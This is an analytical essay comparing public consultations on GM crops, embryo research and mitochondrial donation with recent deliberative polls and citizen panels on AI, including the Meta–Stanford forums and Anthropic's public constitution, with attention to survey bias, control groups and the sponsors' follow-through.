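The Cambridge board dealt with a few laboratories in one city, but national governments have consulted people outside science on larger questions, and in very different ways. In 2003 Britain held an open debate, "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Two decades earlier it had appointed a committee to advise on research with human embryos, and in 2012 the regulator that grew out of the committee's work consulted the public about a new treatment. In Denmark, small panels of lay people questioned experts and reported to parliament.

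| Process | Who set the question | Who took part | When | What the decision-maker did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GM Nation?", 2003 | Ministers chose the subject, and workshops of citizens shaped the questions | Anyone who came forward, plus 77 recruited people | After years of conflict, but before the results of the farm trials | Decided mainly on other evidence |
| Warnock committee, 1982–84 | Ministers | 16 people whom ministers chose | Four years after the first "test-tube baby" | Parliament adopted its main proposals in 1990 |
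| Dialogue on mitochondrial donation, 2012 | Ministers and the regulator | Workshop members, a survey sample and anyone who replied | Before doctors could use the treatment | Parliament allowed the treatment in 2015 |
| Danish consensus conferences, from 1987 | A public board chose the subject, and the panel wrote the questions | About 15 volunteers, chosen for variety | Usually when a political decision was near | Sometimes followed the advice, often only discussed it |

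### A debate in the shadow of BSE

The British government had good reason to expect trouble over GM food. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through British herds in the 1980s, and ministers spent years assuring people that beef was safe. In March 1996 they had to announce that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. Soon afterwards, North American soya containing both GM and ordinary beans reached Europe. Campaigners attacked the fields where the government was testing GM crops, and shops withdrew a GM tomato paste that had caused little controversy a few years before.

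An advisory commission with members from several sides of the argument proposed a national debate. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed to it in July 2002 and commissioned separate reviews of the science and the economics. An independent steering board, which included supporters and opponents of GM farming, ran the debate.

Beckett had fixed the subject, but the board let ordinary people influence the questions. In November 2002 it held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people each, eight of them for people who had taken no active part in the controversy. The debate's official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), explain in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that the organisers wanted to learn how such people made sense of GM crops before writing any materials. The organisers then drew on the workshops when writing the questions for the feedback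 form.

Money was short from the start. Hagan reported in *Public debate or PR stunt?* that the government's advisers called its first offer of £250,000 "derisory". The government eventually doubled it to £500,000, but Malcolm Grant, who chaired the board, recalls in the Open University's *GM* that "we ran the debate on empty the whole time". Michael Meacher, environment minister until June 2003, suspected that the government did not want too many people to join in. Three months before leaving office, he had told Parliament that the government would judge the debate by the opportunities it gave people to understand the issues and make up their own minds (Hansard, 2003). The board also set itself the harder test of whether its report influenced the government.

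### Open meetings and closed groups

The debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Six large meetings drew about 1,000 people in total. Local authorities and other big organisations hosted about 40 more, and voluntary groups held hundreds of smaller ones. Nobody knows exactly how many people came. Rowe and colleagues estimate 20,000, while Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reported at least 8,000.

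*Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008) describes the large meetings. A video played in the background as people arrived. They found booklets with arguments for and against GM crops, but had no time to read them before splitting into small groups. Each group elected a moderator, discussed whatever it liked and reported back to the room. Grant thought sitting around a table forced people to confront one another's views. But they had little chance to absorb any information first, so the meetings were only partly deliberative.

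The board also set up ten closed groups, with 77 members in all, recruited to reflect the make-up of the population. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, the members researched GM crops on their own and kept diaries of what they found. The board intended these groups as a check on the open meetings, which anyone could attend.

### What 36,557 forms can tell us

About 70,000 feedback forms went out and 36,557 came back, according to the official report, which the campaign group GMWatch reprinted in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). The form had 13 statements to agree or disagree with and two open questions, one of which asked when it would be acceptable to grow GM crops in the United Kingdom. The organisers analysed the answers to this question in a random sample of 2,045 forms. In that sample, 54% of respondents never wanted the crops grown, 18% would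 accept them only if there was no risk of contaminating other crops, 13% wanted more research first, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances.

As soon as the debate ended, the evaluators had the polling company MORI interview a representative sample of 1,363 people in their homes. Ipsos MORI's *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. The rest didn't know or didn't answer.

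If the form and the survey measured the same opinion, opponents would have made up 36% of the population but returned 54% of the forms, while everyone else made up 64% and returned 46%. Dividing each group's share of the forms by its share of the population gives 1.5 for opponents and 0.72 for everyone else, so opponents would have been about 2.1 times as likely to return a form. This fairly modest difference would have been enough to turn a minority of the population into a majority of the forms. Collecting more forms would not have helped, because at the same relative rates 54% of even a million replies would still have come from opponents.

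MORI's question was about GM food and the form's was about growing GM crops, and wanting something never to happen is stronger than opposing it. Only 17% of the survey sample strongly opposed GM food. If these were the people who would have ruled out GM crops forever, they were nearly six times as likely as everyone else to return a form.

*Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) made a fairer comparison, using equivalent questions from the form and the survey. The published figures suggest that the two groups had similar worries but very different hopes. Among people who returned a form, 93% agreed that not enough was known about the long-term health effects of GM food, compared with 85% of the survey sample. Only 13% of those who returned a form agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries, compared with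 56% of the survey sample. By the same calculation as before, people who did not expect this benefit were more than eight times as likely to return a form as people who did. Pidgeon and colleagues conclude that British opinion was fragmented, with considerable ambivalence as well as outright opposition.

The biotechnology industry explained the result differently. According to the journalist Michael McCarthy, it claimed that a cluster analysis showed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The official report had sorted the forms into clusters with similar answers, and the two clusters opposed to GM crops contained 47% and 32% of them, or 79% together. If the industry's figure came from this analysis, it shows only that many people agreed. The board searched 200 forms for signs of organisation and found three with an identical list of questions. The National Federation of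 Women's Institutes had urged its members to attend the meetings, but that is a normal part of politics and very different from writing their answers.

### Did people turn against GM crops as they learned more?

Members of the closed groups were less certain than people who came to the open meetings, and generally wanted delay, more tests and firm regulation rather than a permanent ban. After two weeks of reading, they had become more worried about most of the risks, though also more hopeful about medical uses. One of the board's main messages was that the more people engage with GM issues, the harder their attitudes become.

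The evidence for that message is thin. The groups had only 77 people, and the board had no similar group that answered the questions twice without doing the reading. Most members relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties, so they may have been reacting to their sources. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* also describes a letter to *Nature* in which Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend challenged the use of these groups as a control. The organisers replied that the groups were mainly useful for following how opinions changed.

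National opinion was moving the other way. In MORI's polls, opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% after the debate, while the share who neither supported nor opposed it rose from 25% to 39%. These changes may have been unrelated to the debate, but the official report gave little indication that outright opposition was falling.

The evaluators, who worked without payment, judged the events more favourably than their results. People enjoyed the main meetings and thought they were fairly run, but Rowe and colleagues found that the participants were unrepresentative, the time and money were insufficient, and the aims were unclear. The board did not give the evaluators its final list of objectives until after the first workshop. In FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, Nick Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, adds that the survey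 confirmed two of the board's findings: widespread concern about the risks and a wish for independent regulation.

Pidgeon (2004), in *Perceptions and Public Policy*, reports that 77% of the survey sample thought such debates would be useful for other new developments in science and technology. In the same survey, 81% agreed that the general public should be involved in decisions about GM food, but only 45% wanted to be consulted personally. Many people evidently want the public to have a say without taking part themselves, which is an argument for small panels.

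### What the government decided

Beckett announced the government's policy on 9 March 2004. FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004) reports that she saw no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops and agreed in principle to the growing of one kind of GM maize, under two conditions. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out* reports that the government would oppose growing GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the European Union if farmers managed them as in the British trials.

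This decision closely matches the results of the government's farm trials. UK Parliament's *GM crops in the UK* (2004) explains that the GM varieties tolerate weedkillers that would kill ordinary crops, so farmers can control weeds differently. In the trials, GM maize was better for many groups of wildlife than ordinary maize, while GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse. The results came out in October 2003, about three months after the last public meeting, so people had debated the crops without the evidence that seems to have mattered most to the decision.

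Just Food reports that Beckett also expected rules for keeping GM and other crops apart to be in place before anyone grew GM maize commercially. The advisory commission and the European Commission had already called for such rules, so this may not have been a response to the debate, even though respondents had agreed on 95% of the forms that contamination was a risk. Rowe and colleagues found "no clear input from the debate results" in the policy.

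On 31 March Bayer, the company that owned the approved maize, gave up its plans to grow GM crops in Britain. According to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*, the company complained that the government's conditions were still undefined and would cause another open-ended delay. Most of the people who returned forms got the outcome they wanted, but Bayer's reason had little to do with the forms. Shoppers arguably had more influence. The government's economic review found that any short-term benefit from GM crops would be limited, because the public disliked them and supermarkets did not want to sell them.

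### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in 1978. IVF creates embryos outside the body, often more than a couple can use, and nobody had decided what researchers should be allowed to do with the rest. In 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies and safeguards. Fewer than half of its 16 members were doctors or scientists. The others included lawyers, social workers and a theologian. The committee also invited written evidence and received it from hundreds of organisations and individuals.

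In its 1984 report, the committee considered how people ought to treat an embryo, without trying to settle when a human life begins. It concluded that the law should give an embryo some protection, though less than it gives a child or an adult, and that researchers should be allowed to study embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. One member, the embryologist Anne McLaren, had explained the biology to the others. At about 15 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of where the body will form. Until roughly then it can still split into twins, and it has nothing like a nervous system.

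Fourteen days was a compromise, and these facts did not require that number. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. Others wanted to stop when an embryo would normally have finished implanting in the womb, and many opponents wanted no research at all. A limit set in days was also easy to apply, whereas a rule that allowed research until an embryo could feel something would have led to arguments about when that was.

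Not all the members accepted the compromise. Three opposed all research on embryos, and four more objected to creating embryos specially for research. The committee therefore approved that practice by only nine to seven.

Parliament took six years to act on the report, and at first seemed likely to reject it. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents blocked it by using up the time available for debate. Scientists then set up a voluntary licensing system and campaigned alongside families affected by inherited diseases. Some of them began to call an embryo of less than 14 days a "pre-embryo". David Davies, a member of Warnock's committee, objected that this was manipulating words, since the research was equally valuable whatever one called the embryo.

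In April 1990, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease. Days later, MPs decided by 364 votes to 193 to allow embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 adopted the 14-day limit and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license clinics and research. The act barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority and required that they make up fewer than half of its other members.

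A small appointed committee is hardly public participation. Ministers chose the members, most of whom were established professionals, without the lottery or quotas that organisers of citizens' assemblies now use. The wider public took part by writing to MPs and campaigning for and against research until elected politicians decided. The case is good evidence that outsiders can lead and outnumber specialists on a technical subject and still produce a workable rule, but it is no evidence that randomly chosen citizens would have done the same.

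Warnock's 14-day limit was also easier to agree on because, like the Cambridge moratorium, it held up very little research at the time. For decades nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for anything like that long. Two teams came close in 2016, and some scientists soon began asking for a longer limit.

### Mitochondrial donation

The HFEA later had to deal with a treatment that would change what children inherit. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and contain a little DNA, which children get from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Doctors can avoid passing on these faults by moving the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a girl could pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her own children.

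Before asking Parliament to allow this, ministers wanted to know what the public thought. In 2012 the HFEA held workshops where members of the public met twice, surveyed a representative sample of about 1,000 people, talked to patients, held open meetings and published a questionnaire that anyone could answer. The workshops and the survey were broadly favourable, but most people who answered the open questionnaire were against the treatment. As with GM crops, the open questionnaire produced the more hostile result, but this time the organisers had commissioned a survey from the start and could see the difference before they gave any advice.

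The HFEA told ministers in 2013 that there was broad support. Marcy Darnovsky, whose organisation in California opposes inheritable genetic changes, objected that this played down the hostile responses. The HFEA was right to treat the survey as the better guide to how many people held each view. But the number of people who hold a view does not affect whether their arguments are sound, and an opponent who chose to respond may have thought harder about the risks than someone who answered a survey on the doorstep.

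MPs approved the treatment by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015, after a debate of only 90 minutes, and the House of Lords agreed by 280 to 48. The dialogue was one of several influences, as expert panels had also reviewed the safety of the techniques and patients' families had campaigned for them. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births.

### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish method began as an adaptation of an American one. The National Institutes of Health, which had written the guidelines on recombinant DNA, also ran "consensus" conferences in which panels of medical experts assessed new treatments. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body set up in the mid-1980s to assess technology and encourage debate about it, kept the format but put lay people on the panel. Its first conference of this kind, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and farming.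 A typical one worked like this:

1. The board picked a subject that politicians were likely to have to decide on, and appointed a planning group with varied views to oversee the process.
2. It looked for volunteers, at first through newspaper advertisements and later by writing to randomly selected people. It chose about 15 who differed in age, sex, education, occupation and home region.
3. The panel spent two weekends learning the basics. It wrote the questions for the conference and had a say in which experts would answer them.
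4. At the conference, which was open to the public, the experts gave their answers and the panel cross-examined them.
5. The panel withdrew to write its verdict, often working late into the night. It looked for conclusions that everyone could accept.
6. On the last day the panel read its verdict aloud. The experts could correct factual mistakes but could not change the conclusions. The board then sent the report to members of parliament.

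A panel of 15 is far too small to measure public opinion, since each member makes up nearly 7% of the panel. The early panels were also self-selected, though the board could choose a varied group from the applicants. The method is better suited to finding out which questions matter to people without a professional stake, and which of the experts' answers satisfy them.

Some panels seem to have influenced parliament. After the 1987 conference, parliament refused to fund work on genetically modified animals under a new biotechnology programme. A panel on food irradiation in 1989 was sceptical, and parliament limited the practice to dried spices. Another panel that year, on mapping human genes, wanted to stop employers and insurers from using genetic information, and Denmark passed laws restricting this in the 1990s. These decisions don't prove that the panels changed anyone's mind, because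 other bodies gave similar advice and politicians who already wanted a restriction could cite the panel in support.

In 1998 the social scientist Simon Joss published a study of the conferences' effect on the Danish parliament. He found that members generally knew about the conferences and that the conferences had prompted some debates and political initiatives, but direct effects on legislation were much harder to demonstrate. This influence was modest, but it was more than the evaluators of "GM Nation?" could report.

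The method worked less well when other countries copied it. In 1994 the Science Museum in London ran a consensus conference on plant biotechnology with a lay panel. According to the Open University, nobody had settled how the results of that conference, or of "GM Nation?", would feed into policy. The political scientist David Guston, who evaluated an American version held near Boston in 1997, found that the panel had learned a good deal but had very little effect on policy. The London and Boston conferences largely followed the Danish format, but neither had a sponsor whose regular job was to advise the legislature.

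Even in Denmark that arrangement depended on political goodwill. The government withdrew the board's core funding in 2011, and the board had to continue as a private foundation.

### Design, timing, distrust and benefit

These cases differ in so many ways that comparing their overall results can't show why the results differ. Comparisons within a single case, or between similar ones, are more useful.

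The responses on the British forms were disproportionately hostile because of how the consultation was designed. A survey of the same public that summer used similar questions and got much more hopeful answers, so neither BSE nor the date can explain the gap. Running a representative survey alongside an open consultation solves most of this problem, and Pidgeon and colleagues recommend this as standard whenever the organisers want to know what the wider public thinks.

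The design of the panels probably also explains part of the difference in influence. The Danish panels reported to a parliament that expected their reports, whereas the panels modelled on them in London and Boston had no such recipient. Politics also mattered, because Denmark had minority governments for most of this period. Parties outside the government could therefore win votes on technology, and they had a use for independent advice. A British minister whose government had a large majority could more easily ignore a public debate.

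Another fault in the design of "GM Nation?" was that it separated the public from the evidence. Warnock's lay members could question McLaren directly, and the Danish panels could cross-examine experts of their choice. "GM Nation?" ran at the same time as the scientific and economic reviews, so people at its meetings could not question the reviews' findings or suggest what the reviews should study until it was too late.

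It is harder to judge when to involve the public. By 2003 campaigners and companies had been fighting over GM crops for years, and many of the people at the meetings had already taken sides. Pidgeon recommended "upstream" engagement in future, before a technology has important uses or causes much controversy. The next candidate for this approach was nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. In a survey commissioned by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in January 2004, only 19% of people had heard of it and could give any definition. The public thus faces its own version of the Collingridge dilemma, because people who join a debate early have little information on which to base a view. Warnock's committee was luckier with its timing, since by 1982 the public had seen pictures of a healthy IVF baby but embryo research had barely begun.

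Distrust after BSE clearly damaged the British debate. Participants cited BSE as evidence that governments lack good advice and get too close to producers, and many suspected that ministers had already made up their minds. But the dialogue on mitochondrial donation took place in the same country nine years later, so general distrust of government can't be the whole explanation. Mitochondrial donation had a regulator with two decades of experience, led by people from outside the profession, and no equivalent of the multinational seed companies. On the GM forms, 93% agreed that profit was driving the technology more than the public interest.

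The GM forms show the effect of visible medical benefit. The statement about medical uses of non-food GM crops was the only one that did not produce a majority against the technology. On that statement, 23% agreed that such crops could have useful medical benefits, 41% disagreed and 35% were unsure. On benefits for developing countries, 75% disagreed. The same people, with the same distrust of the government, gave both sets of answers, so the kind of benefit must account for much of the difference. Patients could explain what they stood to gain from embryo research, while shoppers would notice no benefit from weedkiller-tolerant maize. Warnock's committee and the HFEA therefore deserve only part of the credit for their success.

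Patients hope AI will lead to cures, and large companies hope to profit from it. The same people could easily welcome AI in a consultation about medicine and be hostile to it in one about work, and neither consultation would be a reliable guide to what they think about the pace of AI development.

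## What public deliberations on AI have found and changed

Several recent deliberations on AI have had a control group, which "GM Nation?" lacked. They were deliberative polls, in which a representative sample answers a survey, deliberates, and then answers it again. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Democracy Technologies, a website on digital participation, reports that organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run polls on AI with Meta and other companies.

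### How a deliberative poll works

Stanford's online version has five steps:

1. A polling company surveys several thousand people and asks who would like to take part. The organisers divide the willing at random into people they invite and a control group.
2. The organisers write a briefing that lists proposals with arguments for and against each, and outside advisers check it for balance and accuracy.
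3. The participants discuss the proposals by video in groups of about ten. Software runs the meeting, limiting each turn to 45 seconds and prompting people who haven't spoken.
4. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in a session for all the groups.
5. The participants and the control group take the survey again.

The participants each answer the final survey alone, whereas the members of the Swiss assembly write recommendations together. Answering alone makes it easier to hold out against a confident majority, but the participants can only answer questions that somebody else has written.

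People may change their answers between the two surveys for reasons unrelated to the discussion, such as a news story or second thoughts about a hasty reply. The control group gives an estimate of how much they would have changed anyway, so the effect of deliberating is

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the effects of a forum on chatbots that Meta and Stanford held in October 2023. Over one weekend, 1,545 people deliberated in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, each country separately, and 1,108 others served as controls. One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service, even without informing that person. American participants' average support fell from 5.11 to 4.15 on a scale from 0 to 10. Support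 among the American controls also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77.

(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

Chang and colleagues calculate −0.595 from unrounded averages. More than a third of the participants' change would therefore probably have happened without the forum, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole change to the discussion.

Subtracting the controls' change from the participants' change isolates the effect of deliberation only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Random assignment should ensure this, but only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who only fill in a survey. In Brazil, the groups differed somewhat even before the discussion, when the controls were 0.67 points more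 favourable to the same proposal than the participants were.

Chang and colleagues report 144 effects, covering 36 proposals in each of four countries, and 30 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, so the forum clearly changed some opinions, though a few of the 30 are probably due to chance. The discussion made no detectable difference in the other 114 cases.

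### More conditional, and somewhat more hopeful

People's support for the three proposals about past conversations depended on the conditions. The table shows how much deliberation changed support for each proposal, after subtracting the change among the controls.

| Chatbots should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | −1.15 | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
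| If the user is informed | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | +0.57 | +0.33 | +0.99 | +0.51 |

None of the German effects is statistically significant, and the only significant effect in the middle row is the Spanish one. In the other three countries, people became less favourable to the use of their conversations without notice and more favourable to it with notice and a delete button. By the end, 78% to 88% of participants in each country supported the version with both safeguards, and 25% to 38% supported the version with neither. The same people moved in both directions depending on the terms, so neither "optimistic" nor "cautious" describes this change well.

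Participants also became more positive about AI in general. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares three Meta forums held in 2023, 2024 and 2025, which covered nine countries. Each time, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their own lives rose, by between 1.1 percentage points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. These figures don't subtract the change in the control groups. Some of the rise may have come from participants trying AI chatbots, since the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% during the 2023 forum.

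| American participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 forum | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2025 forum | 38.2% | 47.2% |

Americans who had just deliberated in 2025 were less positive about AI than Americans who had not yet deliberated in 2023. The change in national mood over those two years was larger than any effect the forums had on people's hopes.

The 2025 forum was about glasses with built-in AI, which Meta sells. That November, 319 Americans discussed what the glasses should record and who should make the rules. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%, and support for recording only at the wearer's direction rose from 73% to 86%. Participants made an exception for some uses, such as helping a blind person interpret a room. Support for no rules on use in public fell from 36% to 24%, but leaving the decision to individuals and social norms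 was still the most popular approach, with 68% in favour. Many participants distrusted the government's motives and doubted that it could enforce a rule.

Some apparent changes of mind in these results are undecided people forming an opinion. Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%, but the share with no opinion fell by almost the same amount, and the average rating barely moved, from 4.05 to 4.25.

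The participants learned more about vocabulary than about the technology. The share who could pick out an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% before the event to 79% after it, but the share who correctly identified what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. This gap in knowledge matters little for a question about privacy, but it would matter more for a panel asked to judge a company's safety test.

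Also in November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a forum on AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that 503 people in the United States and India participated. Participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but more willing to accept them there if a person had to give final approval. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred that it ask about their culture rather than guess from their location. Their support was again conditional, but without before-and-after figures nobody can tell how much of it came from the discussion.

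A month earlier, the Stanford lab had held a poll on Colorado's AI act. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the act's proposals, with control groups of 273 and 67 people. The act covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people, for example in hiring, healthcare and housing. Participants discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of the companies that develop and use such systems. The lab's summary does not report how opinions changed. The Colorado group could reveal only large changes in any case, because a percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, even in a perfectly random sample.

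### Whether discussion changes who agrees with whom

An average can fall because everyone becomes a little less favourable, or because some people change their minds completely while others stay put. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, try to tell these apart by measuring what they call opinion mixing. They take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one who was more favourable before the discussion is still the more favourable one afterwards. The measure, Kendall's τ, is

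τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A lower τ means more mixing. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they later rate it 4, 7 and 10, all three pairs keep their order and τ is 1, even though everyone's rating has risen. If they instead rate it 6, 5 and 8, the first two people have swapped order, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

Goyal and colleagues applied this method to the 2023 chatbot forum and to a larger Meta forum in 2022, in which 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual worlds. Participants' opinions mixed more than those of the controls on 41 of 44 questions in the 2023 forum and 69 of 71 in the 2022 forum.

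The difference was small, however. In the 2023 forum, the median τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, which means that about 34% of the participants' pairs changed order, compared with 31% of the controls' pairs. Deliberation thus added about three pairs in a hundred. Most of the reordering happened without any discussion, presumably because people who have hardly thought about chatbots give rather unstable answers to questions about them.

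Disagreement among participants, measured by the variance of their answers, also fell on 40 of the 44 questions about chatbots. On the median question, it fell by 9.3% among participants and 5.8% among the controls. But in the 2022 forum, participants' disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions. So deliberation doesn't reliably produce consensus or push everyone in the same direction.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the mixing occurred because participants reconsidered their views. People confused by the discussion would also change places, so the researchers examined transcripts from another Stanford event, a 2021 discussion of political and climate reforms with 38 American colleges. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved towards it, including members who had said nothing about it. This link was stronger where speakers justified their views more, but new arguments made no detectable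 difference.

The finding about justification rests on a loose standard. A language model scored the statements, and a statement counted as well justified if it included "examples or anecdotes" supporting the speaker's point, so a vivid story about one unlucky person can score well however rare the case. The event also had no control group, and some of the researchers belong to the Stanford teams that run the platform and the polls.

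### A panel, a constitution and youth forums

Connected by Data, a British campaign group, convened the People's Panel on AI in London in autumn 2023, during the week of the Bletchley Park summit. Its twelve members, chosen by lottery to form a varied group, spent several days at a programme of public talks held alongside the summit, questioned speakers, and discussed what they had heard. Their recommendations included training for people whose work AI changes, a continuing national conversation, and a global body in which citizens would work with independent experts and governments.

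Like the Danish panels, this one was too small to measure opinion, but it could develop demands that no survey had included. Its idea of a global body that includes citizens is more ambitious than anything on Meta's list of proposals. The panel had no official role at the summit, and it can't have influenced the governments' declaration, which they published on the first day, before the panel had reported.

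In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that a language model uses in training to judge and revise its own answers. The participants cast more than 38,000 votes on short statements, 1,127 of which they had written themselves. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into principles. About half the content overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic had written itself, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories.

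This is unusually direct evidence that public input can change how a model behaves without making it less capable. Democracy Technologies quotes Anthropic's description of the exercise as an "online deliberation process". That overstates how much deliberation took place, because the participants received no balanced briefing and didn't discuss the statements with one another. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* says this led to entries such as "AI should be more convenient", which suggest that people didn't know what the list was for. It also objects that a constitution affects only part of a model's training, and that the public had to accept the rest as it was.

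In Canada's youth forums of 2025–26, young people met in Toronto, Montréal, Vancouver and Halifax to work with experts on recommendations for the national AI strategy. The organisers then put the recommendations online for a second, larger group of young people and AI specialists to vote and comment on. The voters strongly agreed with the recommendations. Much like Meta's participants, they wanted better protection, more transparency and more control for users.

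The order makes sense, because a small group has time to write careful proposals and a larger one can test how widely people share them. But the online voters were self-selected, like those who returned the GM forms, so their agreement is weak evidence of what young Canadians in general think. The votes also don't show what the government did with the advice, and officials would have to say which parts of the strategy came from the forums.

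### What the sponsors did with the advice

As with the Danish panels, a later decision that matches the advice doesn't prove that the advice influenced it. The evidence is best when the sponsor commits itself beforehand, then names a specific change and explains why it made that change.

Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) said in advance only that the participants' principles "could then help inform our systems". Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* later credited the forum with guiding features that disclose the use of AI, such as notifications, and the company's strategy on what chatbots may remember about a user. Both fit what participants asked for. But Meta also had good commercial reasons to offer memory, because chatbots that remember their users are more attractive to customers and OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT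 in February 2024.

Meta says the 2022 forum on bullying "played a direct role" in the introduction of "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Naming one feature makes the claim easier to check, but outsiders still have to rely on Meta's own account of the connection. Meta has also promised to keep publishing updates on the effect of each forum, which would at least give outsiders a record to compare with its products.

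A harder test is Meta's later decision to use people's interactions with its AI to choose the content and advertisements they see, starting on 16 December 2025 (Meta, 2025). Meta promised to notify users several weeks beforehand, and they can still adjust their advertising preferences. But iAfrica's *Meta to Use AI Interactions for Personalized Ads Content Starting Dec 16* reports that people who use Meta AI can't opt out of the change.

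The 2023 participants cared about permission as well as notice. At the end of that forum, 43% of the Americans favoured letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalise conversations, but 71% favoured it if the user gave permission. Meta's policy gives notice without asking permission. This doesn't strictly contradict the forum's advice, because the proposals concerned better conversations rather than advertising. Still, a company that wanted to follow the spirit of the advice would have offered a way to refuse, or asked the public about advertising too.

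There is even less evidence that the agents forum changed anything. *People Shaping AI*, an account by Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, quotes Joelle Pineau of Cohere as saying the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", namely security, privacy and safeguards. That may well be true, but when advice confirms what a company is already doing, its effect can't be seen in the company's products. Useful evidence would be a feature that one of the six companies dropped or redesigned because participants objected to it.

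Anthropic's experiment has the most clearly documented effect, though a limited one. In March 2024 the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models and said that it came from the public list. The principle's wording, source and use in a product are all on record, but it was a single principle, and Anthropic chose which one to adopt.

The poll on Colorado's law needed to influence legislators, who still had time to amend the act because the state had postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 the Stanford lab co-hosted a symposium in Washington with Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ro Khanna and staff from Meta and Cohere. The Hoover Institution, another host, reports a discussion of public attitudes to AI and a call for wider consultation, but it reports no decision that followed from a poll.

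### The questions companies leave out

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned deliberative projects by 2024. Critics complain that the companies ask participants how a product should behave, but not whether to build it or how fast. Meta's participants, for example, discussed what a chatbot may remember and how human it should seem, but not whether Meta should train more capable models.

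*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which in 2023 paid ten teams to test ways of consulting the public on how AI should behave. The post argues that OpenAI in effect asked how systems like its own could improve democracy, rather than how to develop those systems democratically. The teams' work was advisory and had no connection to decisions about what to release.

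The choice of questions matters because people who answer a question about how a product should be used can appear to have accepted the product. The forum on glasses offered five proposals for who should decide how people use them in public, including companies, governments and the AI itself, but no option to keep the glasses out of public places. Someone who wanted that could vote for government control in the hope of a ban, but the results would not distinguish them from someone who wanted light regulation and a warning label.

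Meta says it looks for topics that are significant, involve difficult trade-offs, and extend beyond a single product. The pace of frontier AI meets these criteria at least as well as smart glasses do, so the criteria don't explain why Meta left it out.

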